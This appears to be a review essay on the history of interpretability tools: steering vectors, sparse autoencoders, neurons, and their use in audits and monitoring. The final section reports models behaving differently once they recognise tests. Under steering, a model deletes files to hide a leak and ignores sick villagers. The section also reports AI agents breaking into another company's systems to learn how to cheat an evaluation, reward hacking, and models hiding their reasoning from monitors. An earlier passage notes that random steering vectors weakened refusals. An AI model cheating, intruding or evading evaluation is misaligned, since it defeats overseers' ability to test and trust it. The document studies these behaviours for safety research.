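Stronger evidence comes from outside this group. Subramani's team had added a difference in means to GPT-2's activations a year earlier, starting from research on text generation. White and Upchurch subtracted group averages in image networks in 2016, and Giulianelli's team started from probes for grammar. All of them could draw on word vectors or on the image work that followed, so even their methods may share a source in the 2013 word-vector arithmetic, but that also predates the reverse-engineering program.

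The teams working later in 2023 shared too many influences to count as independent. Zou's group built on Turner's and Li's work, Rimsky worked with Turner, and they had all read the same few papers.

### Reliability and side effects

Recent tests have found steering less reliable than the early demonstrations suggested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) starts from a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. The effect varied greatly from one input to the next, and for many inputs the vector pushed behaviour the wrong way. This was partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training pairs were balanced.

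Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and they were mostly the same in both models. This suggests that success depends more on the behaviour and the data than on the model. The vectors also had less effect when Tan's team added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They carried over to these prompts best when the model already tended to behave as intended, which is when steering is least needed.

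In 2025 Joschka Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual pairs give similar differences, so a researcher can predict some of the failures by checking how similar the differences are before steering. If one pair gives (2, 0) and another gives (2, 1), the average, (2, 0.5), represents both fairly well. If they give (2, 0) and (−1, 2), the average, (0.5, 1), resembles neither.

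Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that adding a scaled vector works when a concept lies along a line in the model's activations, but many concepts may lie along a curve. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle. Moving in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday takes the activation through the inside of the circle, where no day lies. Goodfire proposes following the curve instead.

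Steering can also damage the rest of a model's output. The researchers who developed activation addition first claimed that it matched or beat the best methods for reducing toxic language, but they withdrew that claim in a later version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which reports tests on Llama 3. They compared activation addition with language model arithmetic, which combines the predictions of several models and a classifier. In the table, better results have lower toxicity and a higher rate of changing a film review's sentiment. The numbers in brackets are perplexities, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

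| Test | No steering | Activation addition | Language model arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, general prompts | 0.127 (16.0) | 0.101 (20.4) | 0.090 (16.1) |
| Toxicity, posts from the forum /pol/ | 0.323 (19.3) | 0.305 (48.0) | 0.205 (18.7) |
| Positive reviews turned negative | 0.207 (17.2) | 0.395 (29.2) | 0.471 (17.0) |
| Negative reviews turned positive | 0.200 (18.5) | 0.349 (29.3) | 0.459 (17.5) |

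Activation addition changed the output in the intended direction every time, but it made the text much less fluent, and the alternative did better on every test. Activation addition still outperformed prompting the model to change the sentiment, which worked about a quarter of the time. It also barely affected answers to factual questions unrelated to the vector.

Steering can also make models less capable and less safe. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic in 2025, could suppress unwanted personality traits by steering, but strong steering lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge. Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported the same year that even random vectors could make chat models comply with some harmful requests they would normally refuse. A vector made for another purpose may therefore weaken a model's safeguards.

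Steering can still be useful in work such as Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where an average effect across many prompts can be informative even if individual results vary. But the evidence does not support early hopes that adding a "be nice" vector could reliably change what a model values.

### What steering took from the program

Every component of steering existed before March 2020. Upchurch's team applied a difference in means to hidden activations in 2016, Giulianelli's team pushed a language model's hidden state along a probe's direction in 2018, and plug-and-play models steered GPT-2 in 2019. The remaining step was to combine the simplest way of finding a vector with a transformer, and Subramani's team had nearly done this by 2022.

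The standard method needs saved activations, two sets of prompts and subtraction, but no findings about circuits. *Inference-Time Intervention* comes closer to using such findings, since it selects individual attention heads and follows Elhage and colleagues in describing each head as adding its own vector to the residual stream. But it chooses the heads by probe accuracy, and Vig and colleagues had already altered individual heads in 2020. The clearest exception is a steering method from October 2023, in which Eric Todd and colleagues used activation patching to find heads that carry information about a task, such as naming a country's capital. They added up the heads' average outputs to make a vector that triggers the task in other prompts. Their method depended on knowing which components matter, but most steering doesn't use it.

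The reverse-engineering program's strongest claim to credit for activation steering is its personal connections to Turner's team. The team worked at MATS, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity associated with effective altruism. Nanda commented on the original proposal for the maze project, and both he and Olah gave feedback on the GPT-2 results. The wider community gave the team money, colleagues and an audience, and it spread the method quickly. Yet the team was surprised by how well the method worked, which suggests they had not deduced it from the program's theory that features are directions. Their main aim was to control what a network pursues without having to understand it fully.

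Li's team at Harvard would probably have published its version in June 2023 even without that community. Two of its members, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, had worked on concept activation vectors in 2017, and Li had been editing activations since the Othello project. The community may therefore have sped up the arrival of steering by only a matter of weeks, but it probably had a much larger effect on how many people tried it, because a method that needs only two words and a subtraction is easy to learn from a blog post.

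## Sparse autoencoders, 1996 to 2026: an old method adopted to find circuits' parts

Reverse engineers can't start with a chosen concept, as researchers do in probing and steering, because they are trying to find out what a network's parts are. The first Circuits articles treated single neurons as the parts. In a language model, a neuron is a number that a feed-forward layer computes internally by applying a non-linear function to weighted sums of its inputs.

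Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a circuit diagram includes this neuron, a reader can't tell what information passes through it.

Nguyen and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons in image classifiers by 2016, before the program began. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains "mixed selectivity".

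### The superposition hypothesis

The program's main explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network with more features to represent than neurons gives each feature its own direction, even though that many directions can't all be perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | (1, 0) |
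| DNA sequences | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Recipes | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A text in Arabic gives the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU) gives 1, 0 and 0, which correctly indicates Arabic alone. But if a text contains both Arabic and DNA sequences, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features occur together, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. It also makes both neurons polysemantic. The second neuron, for example, is positive for DNA and negative for recipes.

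Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn such an arrangement by themselves. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then restore the original:

h = W x

restored x = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

In one experiment, the network had two numbers for storing five features of differing importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU step never stored more than two.

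The researchers had invented the features, so these experiments show that superposition can happen but don't measure how common it is in real models. Their best evidence on that point was that real networks also contain both clear and polysemantic neurons. In the discussion section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, they expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. They also said the idea was not new. Mathematicians had long studied how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements, a subject called compressed sensing.

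Superposition is also only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is a theory to explain the observed neurons, and describes three other ways they could arise.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models without superposition. They imagined a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average error is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single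 on-or-off neuron leaves no room for superposition. The researchers gave up on this approach and tried to take an ordinary model apart instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store features in superposition, someone who sees only its activations has to work out both the directions and which features are active. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations, f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

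f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and researchers call the whole set a dictionary. Training adjusts the directions, the weights Wₑ and the constants b and bₑ to minimise

loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, while the penalty rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

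Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table and uses them in both its encoder and decoder. Let b be zero, each entry of bₑ be −0.1, and λ be 0.1. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so f = (1.9, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.19, for a loss of 0.20. The list (2.9, 1, 1) would produce the same vector, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but its penalty would be 0.49 and its loss 0.50. Training with this penalty therefore favors "Arabic script" alone over a mixture of all three features.

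Nobody tells the autoencoder what Arabic is. A researcher discovers what a feature represents afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Mathematicians had more powerful algorithms for finding dictionaries, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle their 8 billion activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself couldn't access. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had addressed a similar worry about probes.

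### From photographs to word senses, 1996 to 2021

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They had a program learn a set of patterns from small patches of nature photographs, aiming to rebuild each patch as a sum of only a few patterns. Their loss combined the rebuilding error with a penalty on the patterns' activity. The learned patterns resembled the short edges that the brain cells respond to. The following year they extended the method to learn more patterns than an image patch has dimensions.

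Olshausen and Field's method selected which patterns to use by solving a separate optimisation problem for each image, whereas an autoencoder's encoder selects them in one step. The two methods are otherwise much the same, and Bricken and colleagues call their own problem "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning".

Language researchers adopted sparse coding because the individual entries of a word vector usually mean nothing. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted ordinary word vectors into longer ones whose entries were mostly zero. They then showed people several words that scored high on one entry and one word that scored low. People picked out the low-scoring word more often when the entry came from the sparse vectors than when it came from the originals. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did the conversion with a sparse autoencoder, which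 they called SPINE. Its penalties differed from those of the autoencoder described above, but its purpose and basic design were the same.

In work that first appeared in 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to study ambiguous words. The vector for "tie", for example, is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the piece of clothing and the drawn match. The researchers recovered the senses with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions shared by all words. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), a paper on merging models, describes the finding as a linear superposition of senses. The general idea of superposition was therefore available for word vectors years before the toy models.

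In March 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Yann LeCun and Olshausen extended dictionary learning to transformers by applying it to BERT's activations. Some of the directions they found distinguished between senses of a word, while others, mostly in later layers, responded to sentence patterns or to relationships across long stretches of text. This work came eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding itself.

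### The program adopts the method, 2022 to 2024

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as one way to recover features from superposition, and others soon tried it. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, reported that sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small Pythia models. The features scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability than neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods found.

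Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed study a month later. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The feature they examined most thoroughly responded to Arabic script and came from an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent when it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

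Two further tests made this result more convincing. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a similar feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. When the researchers shuffled the first model's weights and trained a new dictionary on it, they found mostly single-token features and could make little sense of the rest. The dictionaries therefore reflected something the model had learned, not just regularities in the text.

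In May 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

This took resources that earlier users of sparse coding had not had. *Towards Monosemanticity* had 24 authors, compared with four on Yun's paper. Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 work, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, calls mechanistic interpretability "one of our longest-term research bets on AI safety" and argues that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering, no longer science. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders.

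People can't label millions of features by hand, so the method also needed automatic labelling. In 2023 OpenAI published a way to do this for neurons, from a project started by Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In*. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on other texts, and the description is scored on how accurate the prediction is. Researchers later applied the same procedure to dictionary features. It was expensive at first. Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the activity of 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

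### How much the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary that explained a layer completely would rebuild its activations exactly, but real dictionaries rebuild them only approximately. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary recovered 79 percent of the feed-forward layer's contribution, and their largest 94.5 percent. For example, suppose a model's prediction error is 4 normally and 5 with the layer deleted. If replacing the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones gives an error of 4.21, the dictionary has recovered (5 − 4.21) / (5 − 4) = 0.79 of the layer's contribution.

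These percentages look better than they are because deleting a whole layer is a very low baseline. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring how much computing power it would take to train an equally good model from scratch. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually left it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Circuit researchers would have to insert several at once.

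One person who replied agreed that the usual percentages were misleadingly high, and suggested also judging dictionaries by how well people could explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, who by then led the DeepMind team, agreed with Bushnaq's general point but said the conversion to computing power was hard to do accurately. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway, a claim researchers can test on practical tasks.

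### Tests against simpler tools

A good dictionary should contain a feature for any important concept, so it should make classifiers simpler. Sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study neurons, tests this. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k entries of the activation, so if k = 1, it has to detect the concept from a single neuron. The same test works with a dictionary's features in place of neurons.

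In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They chose conditions in which sparse autoencoders might be expected to help, such as few training examples, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. The sparse autoencoder probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not reliably improve its results. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) summarize the study as finding that sparse autoencoders did not outperform standard logistic regression overall.

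AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, also tested steering. It used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a large set of concepts to measure how well each method could detect a concept in text and steer the model to write about it. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

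DeepMind's team reported similar results in March 2025. They had expected a classifier made from a few interpretable features to be more robust than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental properties of the training data. But in their tests, ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in training. The team also reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They gave the method a lower priority but did not consider it useless. They thought they had learned little from six months of work after *Towards Monosemanticity* because they had concentrated on how accurately and sparsely dictionaries reconstructed activations instead of on what the dictionaries could be used for.

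All three comparisons gave the simpler methods an advantage. A probe or a difference in means learns from examples of the concept in question, while the autoencoder has to find its features without knowing which concept will matter, so it would be surprising if the autoencoder won every time. But for a user who already has labelled examples, the simpler method is still the better choice, and it takes far less compute.

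### Finding what nobody looked for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that they are most useful when nobody yet has a concept to label. Bricken and colleagues' best example involves base64, a code that represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, which split into three in the dictionary of 4,096 features. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits, but the researchers couldn't at first tell what the third responded to. It turned out to be base64 that encodes ordinary text, which nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

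DeepMind's team accepts this defence in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which credits sparse autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The paper recommends building a dataset and using simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

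Anthropic's researchers were still using sparse autoencoders this way in 2026. They started with a conversation in which a model had behaved badly and looked at which features were active. They could then turn an interesting feature into a probe for other conversations, or use it in an attribution graph. But even a short conversation could produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concerned grammar or particular words.

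In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to fix this by averaging the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model had to give the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and it answered 95. An ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

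When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of features, it chose the averaged ones as the better complete description of a reply 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right reply from ten less often with the averaged features (74 percent, compared with 95 percent for ordinary ones), because they leave out specific wording. So even for discovery, the standard dictionary is often too detailed.

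### The return to neurons in 2026

In 2026 several groups questioned the premise that neurons were unreadable and dictionaries therefore necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. For the baseline, researchers had often used the output of a feed-forward layer, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves.

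They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the model must choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Circuits made from the layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost fully for the model's choice, as few as when using sparse autoencoder features.

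They also repeated the Dallas experiment from Anthropic's attribution graphs. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capitals" and "say Austin", as in Anthropic's graph. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

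### Dictionary features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked through Anthropic's fellowship program, studied transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Transcoders supply the features in attribution graphs. They searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron.

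In the later layers of many models, such features account for about half of all feature activity, and in Google's Gemma 3 models the figure ranged from 57.9 percent in the smallest to 82.8 percent in the largest. They also seem to be the most trustworthy features. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the 20,480 neurons in the layer when positive and negative activity are counted separately. The other features often stayed close to their random starting values, at least with one of the two training methods.

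Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well each group of features reflects the layer's response to small changes in its input. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. If the remaining features described real computations in the layer, they should have scored higher.

Learned dictionaries still have an advantage for very specific concepts. The researchers looked for features that respond to particular word pairs. In 75.6 percent of cases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with almost none for neurons. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder combined neurons into clean features for "red". Neurons are also less useful in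 early layers, where few transcoder features duplicate them.

### The dispute over clean networks

Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. He argued that the field, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had shown a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads out that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with more modern design features. At least 99 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

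Cammarata proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that neurons grow from one meaning into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job. He admits that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

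Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported the measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those blocks raised the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish random text from passages in which a neuron fired, with 95 percent accuracy.

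Keeping the average error this small can take many neurons, and the number can grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A few hundred neurons may explain one choice between "is" and "are", but explaining everything a large model does with a token would take far more.

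Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, more completely and more understandably than neurons did. This result is compatible with Cammarata's account, since he blames unreadable neurons on old network designs, but it shows that his conclusion can't apply to every network.

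Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. One neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

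Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Probes therefore outperform neurons at detection, as they had outperformed sparse autoencoders, but neurons are already part of the model and need no separate training. Researchers can also look neurons up more easily than before, because Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model internals, announced in *The Residual Stream* (November 2026) that it had added 8.6 million of them from nine models.

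If these results hold up, many circuits won't need a learned dictionary. A dictionary may still help someone who wants a feature for a rare phrase, or a clean feature where several neurons overlap. The case for training tens of millions of features to find a model's real parts is much weaker than it seemed in 2023, because most of the features that reliably reappear were already available in the network.

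### What the program added to sparse coding

The method existed long before March 2020. Olshausen and Field used the same kind of loss in 1996, and SPINE had applied a sparse autoencoder to a language network's word vectors by 2018. The method can be derived without any findings about circuits, from activations, a reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty and the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Arora had already made that assumption in work on word senses.

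Yun's team took the method directly from neuroscience and applied it to transformers in 2021, which is good evidence that others would have done so without the program. The work of Cunningham's and Bricken's teams is weaker evidence. They worked separately and published within weeks of each other, but both were responding to *Toy Models of Superposition*, so their agreement shows that the paper made the next step easy to see.

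The teams that built these autoencoders had much closer ties to the reverse-engineering program than the people who developed probes, erasure or steering. Anthropic's team, which included Olah, wanted to find the features that make up circuits. Sharkey's and Cunningham's teams belonged to the surrounding community and had the same aim. Circuit research gave all three teams a reason to want a complete list of features, whereas Faruqui and Subramanian had only wanted word vectors that people could read.

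That motive, and the money it attracted, probably account for most of what happened after 2022. Someone outside the program would likely have trained dictionaries on larger language models eventually, but probably no one else would have paid for one with 34 million features. The program also improved the method, most clearly with transcoders, and made it far more widely known. By December 2026, however, Anthropic's own team had moved away from the aim that justified the expense. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and that it now gives priority to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

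## Tools used in safety audits and monitoring, 2025 and 2026

Companies that build language models now use several of these tools to look for unsafe behaviour in their own products. Anthropic says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models. Companies use the tools mainly for alignment audits and monitoring. In an alignment audit, researchers investigate, often before release, whether a model has goals or habits that its developer did not intend. In monitoring, an automatic system checks the model's activity during use or training. If these tools came from the search for circuits, then the reverse-engineering program has already proved useful in practice.

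### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2025, describes an audit in which the model did suspiciously well. One test consisted of 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model the chance to do something unethical for its own benefit. In one, the model is an assistant at a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may soon expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

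Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 percent of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Training might have made the model better behaved or better at spotting tests. In the second case, the score would not predict how it behaves with real users.

The researchers first looked for what had changed during training. With a sparse autoencoder, they found four features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". They also used logit diff amplification, a technique from two researchers at Goodfire that exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

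amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the old model gives "test" a score of 0 and "task" a score of 3, while the new one gives them 2 and 3. With α = 1, "test" rises to 4 and "task" stays at 3, so "test" becomes the more likely word. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way made the output mention tests earlier and more often. In one example, the amplified model called a scenario a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

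To find out whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, they steered the model by subtracting a vector at every token. They tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, namely the four above and six more with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the Assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second stated that it was talking with a user. The vector was the first prompt's activation minus the second's at the last token.

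Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent of the honeypots, but the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete anything, but with the "testing" vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered reply had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention the test.

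The effect varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Replies mentioning a test, no steering | Misbehaviour, no steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

To check whether any strong disturbance could make the model misbehave, the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same size as the ten they had selected, and saw no misbehaviour. This control is good for the selected features but weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose sizes were not standardised. The figure of 8 to 9 percent is also the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably inflated it a little. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether to, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave. Anthropic's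 researchers acknowledge that the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

They repeated the experiment in 50 longer conversations, with another model acting as auditor. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed mines releasing mercury and arsenic into the water of three villages. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When they suppressed "fake or suspicious content", it kept putting production first even after reports that villagers were ill. In these conversations, steering mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

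*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, retells the story and concludes that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers were more cautious, noting that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved. Even when steered with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

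According to DeepMind's team, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Computing it takes two short runs of the model, yet in the honeypots it did at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years and which require training a large dictionary. The comparison was not strict, because the two kinds of vector had different strengths. In the longer conversations, the autoencoder feature for "fake or suspicious content" and a prompt-pair vector for fictional versus real scenarios stood out. The autoencoder produced that feature without anyone having to write a prompt for it.

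The prompt-pair method is nearly the same as the one Turner's team used with "Love" and "Hate" in 2023, except that Anthropic subtracted the vector instead of adding it. None of the audit's experiments on test recognition traced a circuit. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect, and suggested that circuit-finding methods might explain it.

### Probes that watch a model at work

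An audit happens once or a few times, but a monitor may have to check every token a model produces, so the amount of computation per token matters much more. Linear probes suit monitoring because they need little computation. If an activation has 10,000 entries, a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, and the model has already computed the activation in the course of running. A separate monitoring model with a billion weights would need roughly a billion multiplications to process the same token, or 100,000 times as many.

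A probe might also detect things that never appear in a model's written output. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only what a model writes will miss more.

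In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found a signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They trained probes to detect reward hacking as it happens. The background was an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

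The title claims more than a probe can show, because activations could differ during cheating for reasons other than the model "knowing" about it. This matters less for a monitor, which needs only a signal that reliably accompanies cheating, than for researchers who want to learn whether a model uses what a probe finds. A monitor's main weakness is new kinds of input, such as the very long texts and many-turn conversations that Google's researchers found difficult for their Gemini probes.

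Probes are the easiest of these tools to trace to their origin. A reward-hacking probe is the same kind of tool that Alain and Bengio described in 2016, but it is trained on labels for cheating rather than labels for image categories such as lions.

### Models with planted secrets

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved in its audit if it had believed every test was real, so nobody can say how closely its behavior under steering matched that. Researchers can create a test with a known answer by training a model to have a secret and then asking others to find it.

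In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to work out what it was. Sparse autoencoders helped, and this is one of their best practical results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later used the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They note, however, that earlier work had depended on access to the data that made the model misbehave. A developer has such data, but an outside auditor may not.

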